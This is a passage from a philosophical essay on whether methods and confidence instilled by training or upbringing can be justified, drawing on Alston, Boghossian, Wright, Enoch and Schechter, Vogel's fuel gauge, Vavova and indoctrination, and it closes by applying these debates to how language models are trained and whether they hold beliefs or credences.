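He argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a belief is justified when it rests on how things appear to the senses and there is no strong enough reason against it. Then each entry on the list can be justified before the person has any justified belief about perception in general, and the entries can support the conclusion.

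Alston rejects the demand that we have reason to think appearances reliable before they can justify anything, because that demand would never end. If the appearance of a tree isn't enough without a justified belief that such appearances are reliable, then the appearance and that belief together shouldn't be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable. We have to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason not to stop at the appearance itself.

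On this account, sensory experience provides the justification as long as perception is reliable, and confidence plays no part. Alston says that people who notice that the argument is circular may lose confidence in it, but that this doesn't change how well it supports its conclusion. By the same reasoning, becoming more confident in the argument wouldn't strengthen that support.

He admits two limits. The argument can't rationally persuade anyone who truly doubts their senses, since that person won't accept the entries on the list. No one can show that they are justified in every premise they use, either. Someone who keeps demanding this will soon have to assume, as an explicit premise, that perception is reliable.

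Alston's argument is also limited because it is conditional. It shows that a source can support itself if it is reliable, but people with an unreliable source could construct an argument of the same form and find it just as convincing. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification*, warns that such arguments may be indiscriminate if their premises are too easily justified.

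Alston later gave a more modest defence, which he summarises in *Reply to Pasnau* (1993). By the time people reflect on their ways of forming beliefs, those ways are already established in their society and entrenched in their minds. He thinks it is rational to continue with them unless something counts against it, and therefore also rational to take them to be reliable, because someone who confidently forms beliefs in a certain way for years is already treating it as reliable. But he means only practical rationality. Epistemic justification requires a way of forming beliefs that makes them likely to be true, and he doesn't claim to have shown that our basic practices meet that standard.

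Of the four accounts, this is the one in which training matters most, since upbringing is what entrenches a practice. However, entrenchment gives people a reason to carry on with the practice and doesn't make its answers any more likely to be true. (Alston did suggest that a practice's being established in a society is a fallible sign of reliability.)

Alston's critic Robert Pasnau objected that anyone who picked a reliable practice by an unreliable procedure would just be lucky. Alston replied that luck doesn't generally prevent justification. If you happen to meet Jones in the street and he answers your question, you can be justified in believing him. This reply supports counting Mei as justified, even though she learned trial division from a teacher who would have taught her anything. It also conflicts with Goldman's requirement that people acquire their methods in a reliable way. But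 meeting Jones is luck in finding evidence, and luck in which method one was taught is less obviously harmless.

### Boghossian on reasoning blindly

In *Blind Reasoning*, a debate between Boghossian and Williamson, Boghossian starts with an ordinary inference. If today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. Today is the 20th, so she is playing there. He asks what makes it reasonable to draw this conclusion.

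The validity of an inference isn't enough to justify the person who makes it. Suppose someone is told only that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ doesn't equal zⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem guarantees that this conclusion is true, but a person who jumps to it knowing nothing of the proof isn't justified in believing it.

The person also can't be required to know first that the inference is valid. To apply the general knowledge that modus ponens is valid to the Argerich case, she would have to reason that all inferences of this form are valid, that this one has the form, and that it is therefore valid. According to Boghossian, she could do this only if she were already justified in using modus ponens. The argument adapts a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

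Boghossian concludes that our most basic inferences must be "blind but blameless". They are blind because we don't rely on any justification for the rule we follow. He suggests they are blameless because reasoning by modus ponens is part of understanding the word "if". Someone who wasn't disposed to reason this way wouldn't have the concept of "if", and so couldn't wonder whether the rule was valid. A person entitled to the rule for this reason can then use it in a rule-circular argument that the rule is valid. *Knowledge of Validity* points out that defenders of such arguments offer them only to people who already reason this way and want to justify their belief that the rule is valid, not to sceptics.

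Confidence in the rule is not needed here either. Boghossian distinguishes being disposed to follow a rule from believing that it works, and entitlement to the rule requires only the disposition. A child who has never thought about modus ponens may be as entitled to use it as a professor of logic.

Timothy Williamson rejects the account of concepts that this depends on. In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, he cites Vann McGee, a logician who published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens. McGee may have been wrong about them, but he obviously understood "if". Demont objects that being entitled to draw an inference is worthless unless one can also justify the claim that the inference is valid.

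Being blameless isn't the same as being justified, so Boghossian needs the claim about understanding to establish justification. Williamson attacks that claim.

### Wright on trust

Crispin Wright's *Warrant for Nothing* (2004) starts from the fact that every inquiry takes something for granted. Someone adding a long column of figures, for example, assumes she isn't forgetting the running total. Wright calls an assumption a presupposition of a project if doubting it would commit a person to doubting that the project is worthwhile or that they can carry it out. He argues that people are entitled to rely on a presupposition if they have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

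This is an entitlement to trust the presupposition, which for Wright is different from having evidence for it. The trust is legitimate because of the structure of inquiry and can't legitimize itself, so being surer that one's memory works doesn't give one more right to rely on it.

Critics object that this shows only that we have to assume something, which is no reason to think it true. In *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, McPherson and Plunkett argue that whatever explains why a source justifies beliefs must include some connection with truth, and they note that Wright challenges this kind of requirement. A second difficulty concerns conclusions that depend on entitlements. If the woman adding figures merely trusts her memory, it is unclear how a total that depends on her memory could be better supported than the trust itself. Wright thinks some risk of this sort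 is unavoidable in any inquiry.

### Enoch and Schechter on projects we can't give up

Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that a good theory should explain why justification can end with modus ponens but not with wishful thinking. It isn't enough to say that justification has to end somewhere. Their own explanation, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, begins with Hans Reichenbach's story of a blind man lost in the mountains who finds a path with his stick. He doesn't know whether the path leads to safety or over a cliff, but he follows it because it is his only chance of getting out.

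Enoch and Schechter think that we are in a similar position when we try to explain the world around us. To do so, we use inference to the best explanation, which means believing whichever hypothesis would best account for the evidence. We have no independent proof that this works. But if it doesn't, we can't explain the world at all, and someone who never tried to would be failing as a rational person. They generalise this into two conditions. A person is justified in using a basic method, unless something counts against it, if there is a project that the person is rationally required to pursue and

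1. the person can succeed in the project by using the method, and
2. the person can't succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

The second condition requires only that if the person can succeed at all, they can succeed by this method, so other methods may work too.

The account applies only to the most fundamental methods in a person's reasoning. We can get evidence about less fundamental methods, so it would be irresponsible to use them without any. The person doesn't have to know that the conditions hold, or have any belief about the method. Enoch and Schechter, like Goldman, reject such requirements because young children couldn't meet them. The person's need for the method justifies using it, and confidence can't make an optional method necessary.

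The main objection is that needing a belief is different from having grounds for it. McPherson and Plunkett imagine Hallie, who believes she sings exactly like Steve Perry of the rock band Journey, despite what she hears and what her friends tell her. If a demon will torture every sentient being unless she keeps this belief, she has an overwhelming practical reason to keep it, but still no evidence that it is true.

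Enoch and Schechter consider a similar threat and reply that a belief-forming method must itself produce the success. If someone promises to let you understand the world as long as you also use some foolish method, your understanding will still come from ordinary reasoning. They add that nobody successfully explains the world with beliefs that are obviously far from the truth.

This reply deals with threats, but McPherson and Plunkett give a subtler example. Sparky is an artificial intelligence with the same evidence, memory and reasoning ability as a woman named Sally. They reach the same ethical conclusions in the same way, but only Sally can deliberate about what to do. If her ethical beliefs are justified because she needs them to deliberate, Sparky's beliefs lack that justification. Yet the two seem equally justified, since they have the same evidence and reason equally well. The example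 counts against any claim that what a thinker needs can affect what its evidence supports.

### Bad methods that support themselves

In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules. The first lets you infer "P tonk Q" from P, for any statements P and Q. The second lets you infer Q from "P tonk Q". Anyone who accepts both rules can prove anything. They can infer "snow is white tonk the rules for 'tonk' are valid" from "snow is white", and then infer that the rules for "tonk" are valid. They can use the same steps to prove that the rules are invalid.

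Tonk is a serious test for Boghossian, because its rules seem to be all there is to understanding the word. He answers that rules can give a word a meaning only if some possible meaning would make them all valid, and that none would do this for both of Prior's rules. This seems right, but it means that a thinker's willingness to follow the rules isn't enough to entitle them to do so. Such a meaning must also exist, and a person could be wrong about whether it does. Enoch and Schechter can exclude tonk more simply, because nobody can explain or plan anything with a rule that supports every conclusion equally.

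A community's oracle is harder to exclude, because it needn't contradict itself. Suppose people ask it about the harvest, illness and the wishes of the gods, and it always says yes when they ask whether its answers are true. On Alston's first account, that answer supports nothing unless the oracle is reliable. On his second, it may be practically rational for people who grew up with the oracle to keep consulting it, as long as other practices don't count against it. When Pasnau cited astrology, witchcraft and dream analysis, Alston doubted that they were distinct practices of the kind he meant, but he agreed that some established practices are unreliable.

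Wright can exclude the oracle's predictions about the harvest, because people can check them against the harvest and have better reason to trust their eyes than the oracle. Its statements about the gods are harder to exclude. If nobody has evidence against them or a more secure way to check them, people who inquire into what the gods want seem to meet both of Wright's conditions. He would need to explain why that inquiry deserves less protection than inquiry into the past, which presupposes memory.

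Enoch and Schechter can say that no one is rationally required to find out what the gods want. They also discuss a community of "counter-inductors", who expect the future to be unlike the past and whose whole way of thinking depends on this. Enoch and Schechter call these people unlucky rather than justified, because they can't succeed by their method. To refute this answer, a critic would need a method that is clearly bad but still good enough for a required project to succeed. Enoch and Schechter conjecture that there isn't one.

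The last-digit rule comes closer than most, since 81% of its answers up to 100 are right, which could be good enough for some purposes. But sorting numbers into primes and others isn't a project that every rational person must pursue, and the rule isn't part of what "prime" means. Most importantly, the learner can find the rule's errors by multiplying, and so doesn't have to take it on trust.

### The fuel gauge

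Jonathan Vogel's fuel-gauge example (2000) shows what goes wrong when people test a method by using it. Roxanne has a gauge that works perfectly, but she has no evidence that it does. One day she sees that it reads "full" and so believes that the tank is full. She combines the two and concludes that the gauge is right this time. She repeats this every day for months, never checking the tank in any other way, and finally concludes that the gauge is reliable.

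Suppose a driver relies only on her fuel gauge's readings to conclude that the gauge works. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. If a reliable process is enough for knowledge, every step seems acceptable. She knows what the gauge reads because she can see it, and she knows how much fuel there is because the gauge is reliable. By simple logic and induction, she then infers from repeated matches between the two that the gauge works. Yet she has plainly not found out that it does.

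The last-digit learner can do the same. She rechecks the last digits of the 40 numbers up to 100 that she classified as prime and finds that all 40 fit her rule, although 17 of them aren't prime. Such a review can catch a misreading, such as 92 for 97, but not a flaw in the rule. In *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*, Schechter calls the first kind of mistake an error of performance and the second an error of competence. If the 40 confirmations make her surer of the rule, her confidence has grown without any new evidence about it, much as a language model's might if developers rewarded it for its own certainty.

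Vogel blames reliabilism for letting Roxanne know how much fuel she has before she has any reason to trust the gauge. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects every theory, including theories about perception, that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Requiring people to know first that their source is reliable rules out Roxanne's reasoning, but it also brings back the original problem about memory and perception.

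Other philosophers look for the fault in the test. Michael Titelbaum objects to "no-lose" investigations, which can support a hypothesis but can never count against it. Jonathan Weisberg objects that Roxanne reuses her conclusions as premises. He argues that her original evidence, a series of gauge readings, doesn't show that the gauge is reliable, and that first inferring from the readings that the tank was full doesn't change this.

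The fault in the test is easiest to see with probabilities. According to Bayes' theorem,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if the rule is correct) / P(result if the rule is faulty).

When the learner rechecks the rule by using it, she will get 40 agreements whether or not the rule is correct. So if she was 95% confident that the rule was correct before the recheck, she should still be 95% confident.

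Suppose she instead picks one of the 40 numbers at random and divides it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the rule is correct, the number will pass. If the rule is right about only 23 of the 40, the chance of a pass is 57.5%, so a pass should raise her confidence to about 97%. If four different numbers pass, it should rise to about 99.5%. But the rule is likely to fail a test of four numbers, and a single failure refutes it. It passed for Ivan's teacher only by bad luck. These tests can raise her confidence only because the rule could fail them, and it cannot fail a recheck by last digits.

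This also explains why a track record for perception is better than one for Roxanne's gauge. Perception can expose its own mistakes, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. Someone who compiled Alston's list of perceptual beliefs could have found that sight and touch kept disagreeing. The list therefore tests the senses to some extent, though it can't rule out an error that affects them all in the same way.

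A final group of philosophers, including James Van Cleve and Michael Bergmann, accept some circular support. Bergmann thinks a circular argument for a source is useless to people who doubt the source, or should doubt it, but can be harmless for everyone else. This fits Alston's view that such arguments can't persuade a doubter. But Bergmann's view doesn't explain what Roxanne gains from months of readings, since she never doubted her gauge. It also leaves open whether learning that training produced one's trust should count as a reason for doubt.

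An independent check can rely on assumptions, as long as it wouldn't make the same mistakes as the method it checks. When the learner divides 91 by 7, she relies on her eyes, her memory and her times tables, but division wouldn't make the same mistakes as the last-digit rule. A table of primes that her teachers compiled by the rule would contain all of the rule's mistakes. If she suspects her times tables, she can test them by counting out rows of pebbles. Alston allows that we may be able to examine any particular assumption in this way, as long as we don't try to examine all of them at once.

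### Which learned methods qualify

"Basic" has two meanings here. For Alston, a source is basic if nobody can make a good case for it without using it. For Enoch and Schechter, a method is basic for a person if it is among the most fundamental in that person's reasoning. Training can make a method basic in Enoch and Schechter's sense, because someone can practise the last-digit rule until they no longer derive its answers from anything else. But it can't make the rule basic in Alston's sense as long as the person can check it another way.

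Some learned methods may be basic in both senses. Children learn to reason with "if" and "all" when they learn to talk, and any argument for reasoning this way would use the same kind of reasoning. Believing what other people say may be another such method. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid counted testimony among our basic sources of belief. People learn much of their language from others, so it is hard to see how they could test testimony in general without relying on some of it. But they can check a particular teacher or textbook against others, so the entitlement to trust testimony doesn't automatically cover everything a teacher says.

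Enoch and Schechter also allow for unusual senses. Norman had no need of his clairvoyance, but a clairvoyant who couldn't find their way around without it might be justified in relying on it, much as other people rely on sight. A person who gradually learned to use such a sense could presumably be justified too, if the sense worked.

Most learned methods can be checked without being used. Schechter gives a thermometer as an example of something a person needs independent reason to trust, and McPherson and Plunkett say the same of DNA tests for paternity. Fuel gauges, statistical tests and the ability to recognise gold also need independent support. Not every user has to test them personally, since a beginner can have good reason to believe an instructor. But somebody must be able to supply evidence that the method works, and the beginner's confidence isn't such evidence.

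Trial division can also be checked without being used, and a proof justifies relying on it. If a number has factors other than 1 and itself, at least one of them is no larger than its square root, because two larger factors would multiply to more than the number. So a person who finds no prime factor up to the square root has shown that the number is prime. The last-digit rule has no such proof, and trusting it can't be excused on the grounds that checking it is impossible. Even someone who has never learned to multiply can see that nine isn't prime by laying out nine pebbles in three equal rows.

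## What follows from learning that one's confidence was trained

People often use a method for years before they find out how they came to trust it. Philosophers disagree about whether finding out can take away justification that a person had until then.

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction. Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what their words mean, while the truth of synthetic statements also depends on what the world is like. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He concluded that, in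 some sense, he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) quotes him as calling this "disturbing", since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. For example, being born in San Francisco may have shaped Elise's views on gay rights without being evidence for them. Irrelevant influences have affected nearly everything people believe, so if learning of one always made a belief irrational, hardly any belief would stay rational. Joshua White (2016), in *The Epistemology of Enculturation*, argues that a belief can remain justified after a person recognises that their culture influenced it. But some discoveries, such as finding out that one has been hypnotised, plainly do matter.

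### Good reasons with an accidental origin

Ronald Dworkin thought Cohen had nothing to worry about. If Cohen has no good reasons for accepting the distinction, he should give it up regardless of where he studied. If he does have good reasons, they are still good after he learns how he came to be persuaded by them, and he can count himself lucky.

Roger White (2010) draws a contrast in *You just believe that because* that helps explain the appeal of this answer. Someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy might explain this belief by saying they remember that the baby's name is Owen. That memory is both a cause of the belief and the person's ground for it. Cohen's choice of university was a cause of his belief but not a ground for it, so learning about it doesn't take away any of his grounds.

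But information can give someone reason to doubt a belief without removing a ground for it or being about the belief's subject. Vavova imagines learning that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. This should make her doubt the belief, just as reading in an atlas that the capital is Augusta should. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence, because it concerns the quality of a person's evidence or reasoning. According to Vavova, Dworkin accepted that his view lets people ignore even the most damning evidence of this kind. Accepting this implication keeps his view consistent, but the implication is a strong reason to reject the view.

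### Whether the worry is really about disagreement

Roger White thinks that the origin of Cohen's belief is a distraction, and that Cohen should be troubled instead by the fact that intelligent, well-informed philosophers disagree with him. Suppose Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen had good reason to think that any it admitted would come to reject the distinction. White grants that this would still undermine Cohen's belief. He attributes this to the strong case that Harvard's professors could evidently make against the distinction, so the worry is still about disagreement. According to Joshua White, Roger White adds that if Oxford had the only graduate school of philosophy in the world, Cohen would have no reason to doubt his belief.

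This may be the right account of Cohen, who discovered the influence on his belief by noticing a disagreement, but it doesn't work for every case. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, anyone who found out should still worry, even though nobody would disagree with them. Vavova also mentions that evolution may have inclined people towards certain beliefs because they aided survival. If evolution had gone differently, there might have been no creatures able to disagree with us, but the worry about our beliefs would remain.

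Vavova concludes that disagreement and news about a belief's origin are two kinds of evidence of error. They often point to different errors. When two people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, one of them has probably made a slip. When everyone from one school gives one answer and everyone from another gives the opposite, something in the teaching is a much more likely explanation than a slip.

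### Whether more than one answer can be rational

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, describes a religious friend, whom she calls Carmen, who was deeply troubled by the thought that she would have had different beliefs if she had grown up somewhere else. Schoenfield argues that people in Carmen's position often needn't be troubled, because the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational opinion, a view called permissivism. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone on one side is irrational. It is also hard to believe that there is an exact number of black ravens, such as 28, that a person must see before it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black.

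On Schoenfield's version of permissivism, what a person should believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, which are how they form opinions from evidence. More than one set of standards can be reasonable. People can keep relying on their own standards after learning where they got them, because they think those standards tend to lead to the truth. Schoenfield doesn't argue that any rational belief is as good as any other, since a person who thought so would have to regard their own beliefs as arbitrary.

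This wouldn't help the last-digit learner. The evidence permits only one answer to whether 91 is prime, and Schoenfield accepts that in such cases, learning where a belief came from can call for much less confidence. It also doesn't help anyone whose upbringing led them to violate their own standards. According to Vavova, Schoenfield thinks this may have happened to Cohen, through reasoning that didn't fit his other beliefs and standards.

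Schoenfield's view is harder to assess when training supplied the standards themselves. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two reasonable sets of standards a juror learned, and the two sets lead to opposite verdicts in a criminal trial. At least one of the verdicts is wrong. Schoenfield would let the juror use her own standards to judge that they are a good guide to the truth. A critic will say that the juror can't rely on those standards here, because the coin toss put them in doubt. They disagree about what a person may rely on when assessing the origins of their own beliefs.

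### Primed

Vavova's answer starts from an imaginary experiment, which she calls Primed. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data about whether animals help chronically ill elderly patients. She knew nothing about the subject before, but the data convince her that pet therapy works, and she buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to say that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that everyone in that half reached the conclusion the cues suggested. They can't tell her which group she was in.

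She may have been in the other group and read the data correctly. But she can't reassure herself by reasoning that pet therapy works and she believes it works, so she must have been lucky enough to escape the priming. This reasoning relies on the judgment that the email gave her reason to doubt.

An experimenter who thinks that pet therapy works could also say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!", and she would be right to dismiss the worry. She could have been primed too, just as she could have been adopted without knowing it. But she has no evidence that anyone primed her, whereas the participant has learned that there was a 50% chance of it.

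Vavova illustrates the difference with two conversations. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats. In the other, the friend confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat and feed it this conversation. The first remark mentions a possibility you could always have thought of, while the second gives you evidence that it may be true. Vavova also uses this difference to reply to Adam Elga, who, as Joshua White reports, argued that learning of irrelevant influences usually just reminds people of a general sceptical worry.

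Vavova uses the figure of 50% for simplicity, but the participant's own conviction is further evidence that she was primed. All of the primed participants were convinced. If only half of the others were, then two-thirds of the convinced participants had been primed, so the probability that she was primed is two-thirds rather than half.

### Vavova's principle

Vavova generalises from this case to the Good Independent Reason Principle, under which people must revise their confidence in a claim, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. Being "mistaken" here includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as believing something false. A reason is "independent" if it doesn't rely on the claim itself or on the person's arguments and evidence for it. The principle leaves open how far and in which direction to revise,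 because that depends on what the influence was and how likely it is to have misled the person.

Whether Cohen can keep his belief depends on what he knows about the two universities. In one of Vavova's variations, he learns that a cook at either Oxford or Harvard has been drugging the food with something that causes false beliefs, but he doesn't learn which university it was. He is then in the same position as the participant. In another, he has reason to think that charismatic teachers sway students more at Harvard than at Oxford, perhaps because Quine was charismatic and the Oxford philosopher A. J. Ayer was dull. He could then keep his belief, because his reason for trusting Oxford does not depend on the distinction itself.

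Cohen in fact thought that the two universities trained philosophers equally well. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of them was leading its students into error, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he had to revise his view.

This is a demanding requirement for someone who reasoned well. Even if Cohen understood the arguments perfectly and the Harvard philosophers did not, he must set those arguments aside while he works out how likely he is to be wrong, just as a participant who read the data correctly must become less sure of what they show. Srinivasan would probably resist this, since she judges that Charles keeps his knowledge when he ignores a trusted authority who calls him oversensitive. The disagreement is partly about whether Charles's reliability can entitle him to more confidence than someone with the same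 information but a less reliable sensitivity should have.

Vavova's principle requires people to revise their beliefs only when they have positive reason to expect error. She compares it with a stricter principle, which requires revision whenever people lack independent reason to think that they are *not* mistaken. The stricter principle would take away people's confidence in memory and perception, which have no independent check.

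The principle therefore doesn't apply to the most thorough training. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to assess his position with, so the principle doesn't require him to revise it. Vavova points out that this doesn't show that his beliefs are in order. Still, the principle can require doubt from someone whose training affected a few beliefs, but not from someone whose training affected all of them.

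### A coin toss between two rules

We can use the primes example to calculate how much confidence a learner should lose. Suppose a learner finds out that her teachers tossed a fair coin and taught her trial division if it landed heads and the last-digit rule if it landed tails. Either way, they trained her until she was 95% confident. She no longer remembers the steps of her method, so she can't tell which one she was taught. Someone draws a number at random from 1 to 100, and her method classifies it as prime.

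Trial division gives that verdict for 25 of the 100 numbers and is right each time. The last-digit rule gives it for 40 and is right 23 times. Since the two rules are equally likely, the probability that her verdict is right is

(25 + 23) / (25 + 40) = 48/65, or about 74%.

This is lower than the average of 100% and 57.5% because the last-digit rule yields "prime" more often. A verdict of "prime" therefore raises the probability that she has the bad rule from 50% to about 62%. A verdict of "not prime" would be right about 98.5% of the time, so the same news about her training gives her much less reason to doubt it.

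The calculation assumes that she considers only the verdict, not which number it was about. The result is the same however sure she feels, because both kinds of training produce the same confidence. Her confidence would be informative only if the two kinds of training tended to produce different amounts of it. For example, if everyone trained in trial division felt 95% sure but only half of those trained in the last-digit rule did, a "prime" verdict held with 95% confidence would be right about 81% of the time.

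The odds of the toss matter too. Vavova notes that a 70% chance of having been primed should worry a person more than a 30% chance. The learner's "prime" verdicts would be correct about 66% of the time if the chance of having the bad rule were 70%, and about 83% of the time if it were 30%.

The effect of learning that one's confidence was trained depends on which method one has. A learner whose method is actually trial division was justified in her high confidence, even on Goldman's strictest conditions, but now has a defeater. A learner with the last-digit rule never had strong justification. She may have had an excuse, but it becomes much weaker if she now knows that her rule may be bad and doesn't check it. On Huemer's view, both learners had some justification and now have less.

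Neither learner has to stay at 74%, because the toss didn't affect her ability to multiply. She can apply her method to 9. If she gets "prime", she has the last-digit rule, and if she gets "not prime", she has trial division. The participant in Primed is worse off, since rereading the data may only repeat the misreading. Cohen could go through the arguments again, but Oxford had also taught him how to judge arguments. Learning where a belief came from lowers a person's confidence for longest when the same training may also have affected their ability to check it.

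### Indoctrination

DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, think that accounts like these leave out what people often mean when they say "you only believe that because of how you were raised". Their example is Ernest, a New York minister in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. His seminary teachers once scolded him for taking an interest in a feminist book. When his radical aunt says that he opposes women's suffrage only because of his upbringing, she means that other people's efforts to control what he believed have made him unable to judge the matter fairly, not that his opinion is an accident.

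According to DiPaolo and Simpson, indoctrination typically involves several of these practices:

- discouraging critical questions
- treating belief as a matter of loyalty to a group
- teaching pupils to trust those who agree and distrust those who don't
- attaching pride to belief and shame to doubt
- repeating claims far more often than ordinary teaching requires

A parent who sternly tells a toddler not to touch the stove isn't indoctrinating her, because she is too young to follow the reasons and the order won't stop her from learning to reason later.

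DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, in the settings where it usually occurs, produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even people who accept a doctrine spread partly by indoctrination should agree. A Christian, for instance, may think that most indoctrination leads people to other religions or to atheism. Someone who learns that they were indoctrinated should therefore respond much as they would on learning that a startling headline came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. If they had been 90% sure that the headline was true, they should now think it is probably false.

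The comparison with satire is too strong for many beliefs. If five incompatible creeds each indoctrinate the same number of people, at least four-fifths of those people end up with a false creed. But incompatible creeds can share many true beliefs, such as that stealing is wrong. On a question with only two possible answers, indoctrination does worse than chance only if indoctrinators tend to choose the wrong one. Unlike satirists, who make up false headlines on purpose, people who indoctrinate children usually believe what they teach. DiPaolo and Simpson say that their argument would survive if indoctrination were merely unreliable, though people would then have to revise less, and this weaker claim is easier to defend.

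They are more persuasive about how a person should investigate. If Ernest asks himself whether he has met his own standards, he will probably say yes, because he thinks he has been trying to meet them. His training may also have taught him how to dismiss objections. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who grew up in a deeply racist community, describes how a child who met an obviously intelligent black person might be told that the person "must have some white blood".

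DiPaolo and Simpson therefore recommend looking for facts about one's education. Ernest could ask relatives what they remember, visit his old school, compare his lessons with those of people raised elsewhere, or spend time away from his community. After leaving his own community at eighteen, Buchanan came to see that its racism rested on false beliefs. The most effective indoctrination hides its own traces, so these methods won't always work.

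The two authors present this as a disagreement with Vavova, who attributes errors from irrelevant influences to ordinary human fallibility. But evidence of indoctrination is the kind of independent reason her principle covers, so they mainly add an account of where to look for it. Such evidence also doesn't show that a method is bad. A strict school could use all five practices to teach trial division. A pupil who later found out how the school worked would have some reason to doubt the method, but could remove that doubt by testing it.

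### Origins that support a belief

Learning how they were trained can also give people reason to be more confident. Suppose the learner in the coin-toss example had been only 60% sure of her "prime" verdicts. Learning about the toss should make her more confident, since those verdicts are right about 74% of the time. If she then found a record showing that the coin had landed heads, she could be almost certain of them, allowing for the occasional slip. The record has to be independent of her method, because rechecking her verdicts by the same method would only be bootstrapping.

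Brinkerhoff (2025), in *Not So Irrelevant*, makes a similar point about social identity, using an example from Briana Toole. Elsabeth and Janie attend a college in a tall building. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair and has noticed that some floors have no push buttons for opening the heavy doors. When the college sends out a survey, she reports that the building isn't accessible, while Janie writes that things seem fine to her. If someone told Elsabeth that she believes this only because she uses a wheelchair, they might be right, but using a wheelchair is what put her in a position to notice the problem.

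The same feature of a person's life can improve their evidence and also bias how they treat it. Brinkerhoff borrows a distinction from Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures between two ways desires affect beliefs. A love of pastries leads someone to find out where the local bakeries are, whereas a father's wish for his daughter to stand out makes him overrate her talent. Brinkerhoff concludes that learning how one's identity shaped a belief can provide evidence of both accuracy and error, which people have to weigh case by case.

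Someone who learns only that training produced their confidence in a method has learned very little about whether that confidence is justified. Training produced the confidence of nearly every competent mathematician, and of everyone who uses the last-digit rule. To judge whether their confidence is justified, they need to know whether the training would have made them just as confident if the method had been bad.

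### When developers train a model to agree

This question also arises for *Claude's Constitution*, a document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Published in January 2026, it describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants the models to have, and Anthropic says that it directly shapes how they behave. In a separate post, Anthropic explains that Claude itself uses the document to write data that the company can use to train later models, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit the document's values.

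Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to endorse the document's core values after careful reflection, both because endorsement would be good for Claude and because merely imposed values seem likely to be brittle. Neither reason depends on Claude's agreement being evidence that the values are right, and Anthropic says it doesn't expect to have got everything right.

Vavova's principle explains why such agreement would be weak evidence. Suppose the training would lead a model to endorse the document 95% of the time if its values were sound and 90% of the time if they were seriously flawed. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of sound values only from 50% to about 51% if the model endorses the document, but lower it to about 33% if the model rejects it. Anthropic asks current Claude models for feedback on the document and says it wants to know if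 Claude comes to disagree with it after genuine reflection. With these figures, such disagreement would be far more informative than agreement, though it could also come from a flaw in the training.

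## Whose output and which procedure is judged in a language model

Suppose a user asks a language model whether 91 is prime, and the model answers, "Yes, I'm 95% sure." Philosophers developed the four positions for people, who have beliefs and form them in some way. To apply any of these positions to the model's answer, we first have to decide whose belief we are judging and which process produced it.

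### Whether the model believes anything

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models don't form beliefs. The program picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns. They compare this to a random walk through a network of words, in which an answer is just the place where the walk stops. Nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. Making the model larger improves its probabilities for words but doesn't give it a view about the world. People, by contrast, form their judgments in a world that corrects them when they are wrong.

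This is a fair description of how the program picks words, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is where we would have to look for a belief. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state where Dallas is. They found one pattern of activity inside the model that represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and another that represented the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The probability of "Austin" had therefore depended on an intermediate step about where Dallas is. That step may not be a belief, but it affected the answer in some of the ways a belief would in a person.

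In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether models have credences, or degrees of belief, such as being 75% sure that it will rain. They first argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. For instance, these researchers worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person, a worry that makes sense only if the model could have confidence of its own to report.

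Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but they think nobody has shown this. Some of the evidence comes from probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal activity. Probes can use the activity a sentence causes to predict better than chance whether the sentence is true, so that activity contains information about truth. But a probe would succeed equally well if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the model represents some claims as true, it may not have degrees of confidence in them.

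They also doubt that researchers know how to measure a model's credences. If a user asks how sure the model is, the figure it gives depends partly on the lottery. Asking a hundred times and counting the answers reduces the role of luck, but the count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. For one-word answers, the chance of each answer at temperature T is proportional to

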